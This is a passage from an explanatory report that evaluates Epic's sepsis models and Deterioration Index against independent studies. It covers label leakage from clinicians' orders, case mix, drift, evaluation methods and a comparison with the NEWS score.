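Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, to separate the effect of limited data from the effect of missing orders. Like the Epic model, it was a penalized logistic regression. Its inputs were vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits.

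| Scores counted | Epic model | Comparison model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Drop | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The comparison model never had the orders, so its drop of 0.09 must come from other things that change when the window closes earlier, such as fewer measurements and weaker physical signs of deterioration. The Epic model faced the same changes but fell by 0.06 more. The simplest explanation is that it had been relying on orders that were no longer available.

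Orders may account for more or less than 0.06 of the 0.15, because the two models differ in more than their access to orders. The comparison model may also depend partly on clinicians' judgment, because a worried nurse takes vital signs more often. Yang and colleagues warn that an earlier cut-off also changes the mix of scores and how common the outcome is among them, so the difference cannot directly measure the contribution of clinical judgment.

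Kamran and colleagues also sorted the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders on file. In every group, the Epic model did worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, and the gap shrank as the number of orders rose. Sparse data is clearly part of the problem, but not all of it. When Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison, Epic's replacement model lost only 0.01 to 0.03, so an early window doesn't sharply reduce every sepsis model's performance. Their data included many short emergency visits, though, which makes the two results hard to compare directly.

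In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said her team suspects that some of the inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally".

This was one hospital, but the late alerts in Colorado, Houston and North Carolina fit the same explanation. The North Carolina team, led by Schertz, wrote that the model "appears to predict sepsis long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis" (quoted in EHRIntelligence).

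Epic dated sepsis from the clinician's intervention, so if it had discarded every score from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, its test would have resembled the strictest Michigan window. Epic's result of 0.76 to 0.83 would then be hard to reconcile with Michigan's 0.47. Epic may have included some scores from after staff had begun to act. For example, if it dated onset from the antibiotic order, it would have kept scores from after an earlier lactate test. The billing codes may also have raised Epic's result by leaving out patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed. Or Epic's three hospitals may have had patients who were easier to rank. Singh's account of Epic's method does not show which explanation is correct.

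### Clinical judgment as a shortcut

Yang and colleagues explain why label leakage is often hard for even a careful developer to catch. If a developer uses a discharge code or a later note to predict something earlier in the stay, the model depends on data that would not exist at the bedside, and anyone who checks the time stamps can find the mistake. But if a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:30 and the model uses the order at 10:45, the time stamps are correct. The problem is that the order exists because the doctor is already worried.

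Developers fit a model by reducing its average error. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish a falling blood pressure from a doctor's response to it, so whichever predicts the label better tends to get more weight. Clinicians' behavior can be a strong predictor. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models using only administrative data and records of care-team activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models built on full records.

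Removing antibiotic orders from the inputs helps, but the label still depends on doctors' judgment. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a model can reach a high AUROC partly by predicting what doctors will order. Treatment may also make a model look worse than it is. If early antibiotics stop a patient's organs from failing, the patient may never meet the criteria, and the tester will count a correct early alert as a false alarm.

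Even the strictest Michigan window relies on a stand-in for suspicion of sepsis. The window would be too generous to the model if a doctor worried for an hour before ordering anything, and too harsh if a nurse sent a lactate test only because a protocol required it. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different stand-ins, and Kamran and colleagues partly do this by reporting separate results for cultures, fluids and other orders.

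A model that depends on staff behavior could also be less reliable at a new hospital, where staff may test and monitor patients differently. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this by training models to predict deaths in intensive care, using data from 7,762 patients at one institution. Adding information about when and how often staff took measurements improved predictions for later patients at that institution, raising the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. Among 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, the same information gave no clear benefit, and the AUROC went from 0.819 to 0.818. Adding trends in the patients' physiology improved predictions in both groups.

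These differences are far too small to explain Epic's gap, and the task is different. Pike also found that timing information did carry over when the training patients came from many hospitals, whereas Epic's came from three organizations.

### Sicker patients are harder to rank

The nine-hospital study that dominates the pooled estimate for the first Epic model is a 2023 research letter by Lyons and colleagues, based on more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital:

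| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. A high sepsis rate cannot directly lower the AUROC, so the more plausible reason is that these hospitals also have very ill patients without sepsis. A patient on chemotherapy may have an abnormal white cell count and a fast pulse without an infection, and liver disease can cause a low platelet count. According to the University of Michigan IHPI, Lyons and colleagues offered a similar explanation and suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

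The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC depends heavily on hospitals A and B. It is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two. Hospital H had less sepsis than hospital E but a much lower AUROC. Something else must vary between these hospitals, perhaps how staff order tests or how completely they keep records. With only nine hospitals, it is hard to tell which differences matter.

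In some ways, Michigan Medicine resembles the hospitals where prediction was harder. In Kamran and colleagues' data, 31% of hospitalizations involved a patient with cancer and 29% a patient with chronic kidney disease. The model's AUROC there, 0.62 to 0.63, is in the middle of the network's range.

Case mix can change the result substantially. The best and worst hospitals differ by 0.18, about the size of the gap between Michigan's figure and Epic's. But even the best hospital in the network, at 0.72, is below the bottom of Epic's range. The stronger evidence for case mix is from 2026, when Wong and colleagues found that the original model's results ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, using the same label and cut-off at each. The model can apparently produce a figure like Epic's if the data include enough easy emergency visits, even when the tester discards every score from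 after onset.

Outsiders would have difficulty checking whether Epic's own test patients were that easy, because the three organizations that supplied the data are anonymous, according to Kamran and colleagues.

### Changes over time

Drift is a change in a model's performance as patients, practice or records change. The most visible possible example came in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the Epic model's alerts at four health systems before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The study used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

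Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on a typical day, and 953 of them (9%) triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts (21%). Patient numbers had fallen by 35%, mainly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but alerts had risen by 43%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the volume, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

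The missing surgical patients explain only part of the increase in the alert rate. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to 14% (the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The further rise to 21% must have come from the patients who remained.

That doesn't mean the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, so high scores may have been right for many of them. In Piatek's article for Michigan Medicine, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh offered both explanations: the patients were more critically ill, and the model may also have worked less well on an unfamiliar mix of cases. Even correct alerts could have been poorly suited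 to these patients, because hospitals had mostly designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

The limited evidence on accuracy suggests little change in how well the model ranked patients. Kamran and colleagues, whose data included most of 2020, found an AUROC of 0.62 for scores recorded before patients met the sepsis criteria, almost the same as the 0.63 from the earlier Michigan study. They also cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in alerts. This can happen if everyone's score rises by a similar amount, because many more patients then cross a fixed threshold while their order stays the same.

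COVID-19 cannot explain the original gap in any case, because the first Michigan study's data ended in October 2019.

A slower kind of drift is possible. Epic's training data ended in 2015, the year US hospitals had to start reporting on SEP-1. Kamran and colleagues point out that SEP-1 gives hospitals a reason to treat possible sepsis early. If doctors began ordering lactate tests and antibiotics sooner and for more patients, an order would have become weaker evidence of sepsis than it was when Epic set the weights. A model that relied on orders would then lose more accuracy than one that relied on blood pressure. This is a guess, and testing it would require running the original model on patients from before and after 2015 at the same hospitals, with the same label and cut-off.

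## Is the rebuilt sepsis model better?

Epic replaced its sepsis model with version 2 in 2022. Two studies have since compared the versions, and version 2 ranked patients better in both. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, staff using version 2 check about half as many patients for each case they find. But most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. Its best AUROCs also come from counting one score per visit, and a team that counted scores hour by hour got a much worse result.

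### What Epic changed

Epic began work on the new model in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022, according to a company statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The Michigan study came out in June 2021, so its publication can't have prompted the rebuild, although it may have influenced what Epic built.

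The first model added up weighted inputs. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which is a large set of small decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the patient, such as whether the heart rate is above 110 and whether the temperature is above 38°C, and produces a number that depends on the answers. In outline, the fitting procedure builds the trees one at a time:

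1. It gives every past patient the same starting risk, say 3%.
2. It calculates an error for each patient: the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis) minus the predicted risk. At the start, a patient with sepsis has an error of 0.97 and a patient without it has an error of −0.03.
3. It fits a small tree that predicts those errors from the inputs.
4. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to each patient's running total, recalculates the risks and goes back to step 2.

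For a patient with inputs x, the total after m rounds and the resulting risk are:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν·hₘ(x), and risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Fₘ(x)))

Here hₘ is the newest tree, and ν is a small number, often around 0.1, that limits each tree's influence.

In the first model, a fast heart rate added the same amount to every patient's sum. The trees in version 2 can give it more weight in a patient who also has a fever. They can also handle missing data, for example by putting patients with no lactate result on a separate branch. This leaves room for label leakage, because a missing lactate result may mean only that no doctor was worried. Version 2 also still relies on what staff do, since its inputs include drugs given and procedures.

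Epic also changed the label from billing codes to the Sepsis-3 definition. Its spokesperson told Becker's that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". The dates support this, since the training data ended in 2015 and the definition came out in 2016. But the first model seems to have reached hospitals in 2017 or 2018, so Epic probably had time to test it against the new definition before selling it widely.

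The third change was local training, or refitting the model on a hospital's own past patients before use. Epic now recommends this, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the model type, the inputs and the settings for the fitting procedure. The hospital group's staff matched each input to its equivalent in their records, then fitted the model to about 250,000 adult encounters from January to May 2023. Dutta and colleagues tested the fitted model on patients from March to August 2024.

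### Results at four health systems

The largest test of version 2 is the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. It covers 227,091 encounters, of which 7,401 involved sepsis, at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one score per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
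| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| AUROC, every score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Epic employees had told Wong and colleagues that version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in the company's own tests. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88. The independent results are about as good as Epic's or better, unlike those for the first model. One likely reason is that Epic and the outside teams now use the same definition of sepsis and both count one score per encounter.

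On the same patients, version 2 beat the original model at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, the original's PPV was 7% to 14%, so staff would check 7 to 14 patients for each case of sepsis. With version 2, they would check 4 to 8.

This comparison favored version 2 in three ways. The hospitals had refitted version 2 to their own patients, while the original used the same fixed weights at every hospital. The test used the Sepsis-3 label, which Epic had also used to train version 2. And only version 2 was sending alerts, so any cultures and antibiotics those alerts prompted would have counted in its favor. A hospital would get the first two advantages by switching, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the trees, the label or the refitting.

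The first smaller comparison also favored version 2. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) tested both versions on 35,076 emergency department encounters at a safety-net hospital. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC was 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for the original. Currey and Tarabichi also coauthored the four-system study, which includes a safety-net hospital, so the two studies may share some patients and shouldn't count as fully separate evidence.

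### The patients with no early score

Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the results of a complete blood count, which includes the white cell count, are not yet back. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded those scores. That left no usable score for patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, so the researchers excluded them. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

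These patients had sepsis, and the model could not have warned anyone about them. Counting them as misses lowers the 60% sensitivity to about 54% at Emory, 51% at OHSU, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% at Michigan.

The practical loss is probably smaller than that. A patient who meets the criteria within an hour of arriving is often visibly ill, and an alert could have saved at most a few minutes. But this gap depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory returns blood counts, so a hospital that hopes to use the model on arriving patients should know its laboratory's turnaround time.

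### Why the results vary between hospitals

The AUROC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, than at Michigan and OHSU, where most began later. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis acquired outside the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay, when the patient often has several other problems. They also note that Michigan and OHSU contributed only patients from large referral centers, which treat more complicated cases.

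The median stay for patients without sepsis also differed, at about five hours at MetroHealth and about 17 hours at Michigan. Patients with brief visits are easier for the model to distinguish from those with sepsis, as they were at Mass General Brigham.

Triage categories at Mass General Brigham show the same pattern. The Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.95 among patients whom emergency nurses had classed as less urgent, although only 30 of them had sepsis, and 0.74 among patients who needed immediate care. The model is best at separating sick people from well people, which emergency staff can often do themselves.

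At Michigan, a threshold of 14 would have flagged about 6,100 encounters over the four months of the study, or roughly 50 a day. About seven of those 50 patients would have gone on to develop sepsis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites, where it would also have produced more false alarms than the table shows.

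### Does version 2 warn staff before they act?

The first model performed no better than chance in the strictest Michigan test, which discarded scores from after clinicians began to respond. Version 2 performed much better in a similar test by Wong and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 using only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. For the patients it caught, the median warning came 1.4 hours before that first order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan.

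Those times leave out the 40% or more of patients whom the model missed. They are also little help in judging whether staff would have found a warning convincing, since it would have appeared among several false ones.

Dutta and colleagues' silent trial had more mixed results. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not change when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. They write in their discussion that they found no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis, which fits the culture and antibiotic results but not the lactate result.

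The drop may have more to do with which patients remained in the comparison than with label leakage. The study also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Unlike the AUROC, it tends to rise when the condition is more common. In the lactate analysis, it rose from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUROC fell. Both changes would make sense if the analysis had kept mainly patients who had a lactate test at some point. Sepsis is more common in that group, and the patients without sepsis are ill enough to have worried a doctor, so they are harder to rank below those with sepsis.

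If that explanation is right, 0.75 is still a useful figure. It describes how well version 2 sorts the patients doctors are unsure about, before the doctors order the test. A hospital would most want help with these patients.

### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.94 (SEP-1), 0.89 (Sepsis-3) and 0.85 (the Adult Sepsis Event). That 0.09 gap is larger than the gap between many competing models, so a hospital can't compare two products by their advertised AUROCs unless both companies used the same definition.

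The model did best under SEP-1, even though Epic designed it to predict Sepsis-3. Timing is a likely reason. The test used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, so a later onset gave the model more time and more data. The median onset was latest under SEP-1 and earliest under the Adult Sepsis Event, which matches the order of the AUROCs. By the time a patient shows the last sign that SEP-1 requires, the record also usually contains several abnormal measurements that the model can use.

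For Sepsis-3, a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity against false alarms. It caught 82% of cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Higher thresholds raised this last figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), but never above 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached.

Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. More than a third of these patients reached it, and about one in five of those who did had sepsis.

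### One score per visit, or every score?

Nearly all the good AUROCs for version 2 come from encounter-level evaluation. Tuttle and colleagues compared that method with prediction-level evaluation in a preprint covering 31,951 visits to three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston between August and October 2024. The model ran silently, and the hospitals had not refitted it. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 visits, or 3.3%.

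For the encounter-level test, the team used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole visit if the patient never had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, close to the results from hospitals that had refitted the model. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of cases, with a median warning of two hours, and gave about six false alerts for every true one.

For the prediction-level test, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They did this every hour, starting two hours into the visit. They then calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

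An invented example shows how the same scores can produce such different results. Patient A develops sepsis at hour 18. Patients B, C and D go home after their first score, and patient E stays on the ward without developing sepsis.

| Patient | Hour 4 | Hour 8 | Hour 12 | Hour 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sepsis at hour 18) | 22 | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| B (no sepsis) | 3 | home | home | home |
| C (no sepsis) | 5 | home | home | home |
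| D (no sepsis) | 2 | home | home | home |
| E (no sepsis) | 12 | 14 | 20 | 11 |

If each visit is represented by its highest score, Patient A has a 24 and the other four patients have 3, 5, 2 and 20. Patient A ranks above all four, so the AUROC is 1.

Only patient A's 8 at hour 12 and 24 at hour 16 came within eight hours of sepsis, so only those two scores should be high. The other nine should be low, including patient A's 22 at hour 4, 14 hours before sepsis began. The 24 is higher than all nine, but the 8 is higher than only four. Pooling every score therefore gives 13 correct pairs out of 18, an AUROC of 0.72.

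**The hour-by-hour method** compares every score with the others from the same hour. At hour 12, the only pair is patient A's 8 and patient E's 20, which the model ranks wrongly. At hour 16, the only pair is 24 and 11, which it ranks correctly. The average is 0.5, no better than chance.

Using only the highest score ignores patient A's low score six hours before sepsis and the false alarm at hour 4. It also counts each of the three brief visits as much as patient E's long one. Pooling the scores includes the low score, but the model still gets credit for ranking patient A above people who went home long before. The hourly method avoids this by comparing only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time.

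The Tufts data had the same features. The median visit without sepsis lasted 4.7 hours, so more than half of the patients without sepsis had left by the fifth hour, and these were the easy ones to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The hourly average therefore gave most of its weight to patients with longer stays, who are harder to tell apart.

### Why other teams found a smaller gap

Wong and colleagues also counted every score, but their AUROCs fell by only 0.03 to 0.07, ending between 0.75 and 0.86. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.84 when they looked eight hours ahead. Both teams appear to have pooled scores from all hours of all visits, as in the second calculation above.

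A model also does better in a pooled test if it gives higher scores to new arrivals, because sepsis is more common early in a visit. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. About 14% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 2% or 3% later. The hourly method removes this advantage, but it also skips the first two hours, when the model may find some of its easiest cases.

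Besides differing in method, the Tufts hospitals used the version of the model that had not been refitted, though this doesn't explain why it did so well with one score per visit. Tuttle and colleagues also write that they defined sepsis using a 2-point rise in qSOFA, the quick bedside score, rather than in the full SOFA score that Sepsis-3 requires. If that isn't a reporting error, they tested the model on a somewhat different condition. To separate these causes, someone would need to run the pooled and hourly calculations on the same hospital's scores.

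Which figure is more relevant therefore depends on who is using the model, and neither 0.62 nor 0.86 is its "true" accuracy. The hourly result is more relevant to a doctor who wants to know which of several patients admitted that morning is about to develop sepsis, while the pooled result is more relevant to a central team that watches every patient in the building, including those in the emergency department.

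The studies differ much less on workload. When Wong and colleagues looked four hours ahead, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one case. At Tufts, where the study looked eight hours ahead, the number was about 25. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) had already warned hospitals against relying on the AUROC (also called the C-statistic) when choosing a warning score, because patients deteriorate on only about 2% of patient-days.

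Choosing a score by how long before the event it was calculated causes another problem, because nobody on a ward knows in advance when sepsis will begin. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, showed that this affects training as well as testing. They trained some models to predict death in hospital using data from a fixed period before the outcome, and others using data from times chosen without reference to it. On test data that resembled real use, the AUROC was 0.831 with the first approach and 0.882 with the second. For predicting low potassium, the figures were 0.740 and 0.829.

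Researchers at Michigan had described this problem four years before Epic released version 2. One coauthor, Jenna Wiens, later led the work on scores recorded before treatment. Counting every score was not new either. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a 2021 test of a deterioration model, evaluated the model both per observation and per encounter.

### What happens when hospitals silence repeat alerts

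Wong and colleagues simulated suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, which was highest just after admission, but the positive predictive value stayed low.

When Tuttle and colleagues repeated their hourly test with the same eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which blocks the more useful alert closer to onset. In the invented example, with a threshold of 20, patient A would trigger an alert at hour 4, and the software would then stay silent until hour 12. Staff would still get the alert at hour 16, but if sepsis had begun at hour 12, they would have had no second warning before onset.

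This is a real danger, but 0.53 probably exaggerates it. If a nurse examines patient A at hour 4 and then watches them more closely, the first alert has done some good even though sepsis is 14 hours away. The test doesn't measure that benefit. The harm is greatest when staff dismiss the first alert and then assume the patient is safe because no more alerts follow.

### Hospitals that still use the first version

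Epic now points to version 2 when critics cite the old results. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a company spokesperson said that the pooled estimates by Patel and colleagues mostly covered first-generation models, and that outside researchers had validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. That is a fair reply about the AUROC, but the same validation found that 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

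The rebuilt model also doesn't help patients at hospitals that haven't switched to it. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organizations, representing 731 hospitals, were using version 2, according to Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study criticized it.

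The work of local training may be one reason. Staff have to match dozens of inputs to their own records, refit the model and choose a new threshold. A small hospital might also need many years to collect as many encounters as Mass General Brigham used. But the Tufts hospitals got an encounter-level AUROC of 0.86 without refitting, which suggests a hospital may not need a large data set of its own to do better than version 1. It would still need to test the new model on its own patients, because a threshold that works well at Emory would miss many more cases at Michigan.

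## Did deterioration scores and other proprietary models fail in the same way?

Not all proprietary models failed in the same way. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of five Epic prediction tools, and the Epic Deterioration Index came closest to its developer's figure, with an AUROC of 0.79 against Epic's 0.80. The readmission model fell slightly short of Epic's figure, while the first sepsis model, the end-of-life index and the missed-appointment model fell well short. But even the Deterioration Index raises many false alarms, and it ranks patients about as well as a free score a nurse can calculate by hand.

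### How the Deterioration Index works

Epic built its Deterioration Index from more than 130,000 hospitalizations at three organizations between 2012 and 2016, and released it in 2017. Like the sepsis model, it gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) lists inputs such as age, vital signs, blood tests, and nurses' assessments of consciousness and oxygen needs. The list doesn't include drug orders, which the first sepsis model used.

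The index is an ordinal logistic regression, according to Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. This method suits outcomes that have a natural order. Here the order is no event, then an escalation of care within 12 hours (a move to intensive care or a call to an emergency team), then death within 38 hours. In the usual form of the method, one weighted sum s serves for both levels, and only the cut-off changes:

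P(escalation or death) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₁ − s)), and P(death) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₂ − s)), with c₂ larger than c₁

Epic lets hospitals set a medium-risk and a high-risk threshold to match these two levels.

The index uses only the latest value of each input. Singh and colleagues found that this made a patient's score swing widely from one calculation to the next, and they advised hospitals to check whether a patient had ever crossed a threshold.

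### How solid is the 0.79?

Patel and colleagues registered their plan in advance, screened 2,348 records and kept 22 articles. Seven of these tested the Deterioration Index. The team counted each hospital or patient group separately, which gave 15 AUROCs ranging from 0.63 to 0.85. They averaged these with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true AUROC differs between hospitals, so the range again matters more than the average.

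The evidence is also narrow, because 12 of the 15 results come from two health systems. Seven are from one study of the Yale New Haven system, which supplied two-thirds of the encounters. The other five are from Michigan Medicine, and three of those cover COVID-19 patients from overlapping months of 2020, so some patients probably count more than once. The pool leaves out Byrd and colleagues' study of eight hospitals, but adding its AUROC would lower the simple average by less than 0.01.

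A bigger problem is that the 15 results don't all measure the same thing. Some use the highest score in each encounter, some use every score, and the Yale study drew one score at random from each encounter. Epic's own figure fell from 0.801 to 0.710 when the company switched in late 2022 from encounter-level evaluation to evaluating every score. Epic said the new method "more accurately represents the experience clinicians have when using the model".

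| Patients | AUROC, highest score per encounter | AUROC, every score |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own tests | 0.801 | 0.710 |
| Michigan, 2019, no COVID-19 | 0.803 | 0.763 |
| Michigan, 2020, COVID-19 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Eight University of Minnesota system hospitals, 2021 | 0.685 | 0.759 |

The Michigan figures come from *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* and the Minnesota figures from Byrd and colleagues. All the outside results are better than Epic's when every score counts. When only the highest score counts, Michigan's result matches Epic's and Minnesota's is well below it.

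One possible reason is the definition of deterioration. About 10% of the Minnesota encounters involved deterioration, compared with 4% in the 2019 Michigan data, so the Minnesota definition may have included more transfers that followed no obvious decline. Minnesota's records also didn't include calls to emergency teams, one of the events Epic had trained the index to predict.

Most of the researchers whose studies Patel and colleagues pooled were comparing the index with a model they had built or were trying to improve. They had little reason to overstate the index's performance, which makes the agreement with Epic's original figure more convincing.

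### Did the index give staff new information?

The first sepsis model failed largely because its accurate scores came after clinicians had started to act. The Deterioration Index seems less dependent on late scores. At Michigan, its encounter-level AUROC fell only from 0.803 to 0.759 when researchers excluded every score from the 24 hours before the event. In the strictest test there, the sepsis model's AUROC fell to 0.47.

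These tests are different, though, because none of these studies discarded scores from after the first sign that a doctor was worried, and a doctor may worry about a patient for days before moving them to intensive care. The index could still be reflecting staff concern indirectly, since staff are more likely to measure blood pH in a patient who looks unwell.

Byrd and colleagues read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated and found no preventable cases. Staff already knew that most of the patients were critically ill, or had moved them to intensive care for closer monitoring. A sample this small from one hospital group isn't conclusive, but it suggests that many correct alerts would have told staff nothing new.

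### A free score does about as well

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 encounters at seven Yale New Haven campuses between 2019 and 2023. In 4.6% of encounters, the patient died on a ward or went directly from a ward to intensive care. The AUROC measured how well each score predicted that this would happen within the next 24 hours.

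One of the six was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points system for vital signs published by Britain's Royal College of Physicians. A panel of clinicians chose the points by judgment instead of fitting them to data. To compare false alarms, Edelson and colleagues took the standard medium-risk threshold for NEWS, a score of 5, and found the threshold at which each of the other five scores had about the same sensitivity.

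| Score and threshold | AUROC | PPV, every score | Encounters flagged | Deteriorating patients flagged | PPV, per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 20% | 84% | 19% |
| NEWS, 5 | 0.829 | 9.5% | 32% | 84% | 12% |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 0.828 | 6.9% | 21% | 71% | 15% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 0.808 | 6.3% | 33% | 82% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The other two scores were NEWS2, an update of NEWS that performed almost the same, and the older Modified Early Warning Score, which had the lowest AUROC at 0.757.

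NEWS had a higher AUROC than Epic's index at all seven campuses. Epic's index had its lowest AUROC, 0.727, at the campus with the oldest patients and the highest rates of death and transfer to intensive care. The first sepsis model also tended to do worse at hospitals with sicker patients.

The PPV of 6.3% means staff would check about 16 high scores for each one that preceded a deterioration within a day. Edelson and colleagues chose that threshold for the comparison, so the 6.3% isn't evidence of what hospitals experience. When each patient is counted once, the index's PPV is 11%, close to the figure for NEWS.

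At a higher threshold, the median warning time was 1 hour for Epic's index, 8 hours for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART. The median for Epic's index was bound to be low because it missed 46% of cases at that threshold, and Edelson and colleagues counted every missed case as a warning of zero hours. At the lower threshold, where it missed far fewer cases, its median was 31 hours, the same as for NEWS.

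eCART's lead is large enough to matter. At the lower threshold it flagged about 48,000 fewer patients than Epic's index and still caught slightly more of the deteriorations. Edelson and colleagues credit its tree-based design and its use of trends, such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. Trends can help a model distinguish a patient who is getting worse from one whose abnormal heart rhythm is long-standing and stable.

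However, the two lead researchers had a financial interest in the result. According to the disclosures in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and both Edelson and Churpek have eCART patents that earn royalties. The Epic and Rothman scores also came from live use, while the team calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, which may have given those two scores cleaner data. Researchers without a stake in eCART should repeat the comparison with every score running live.

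The same competing interest applies to the comparison with NEWS, because a poor result for Epic's index helps a competitor. Other teams got different results. In the 2019 Michigan data, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports a small lead for Epic's index over NEWS when every score is counted (0.763 against 0.745) and no clear lead per encounter (0.803 against 0.797). Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the index also appeared to beat NEWS at Vanderbilt. The two are probably about equal, and which performs better depends on the hospital and the label.

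NEWS is not a gold standard. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 papers that developed or tested such scores and rated every one at high risk of bias. Only 15% of the validations it examined checked calibration. But anyone can test a public score like NEWS and see why it gave a patient a particular number.

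### The Rothman Index

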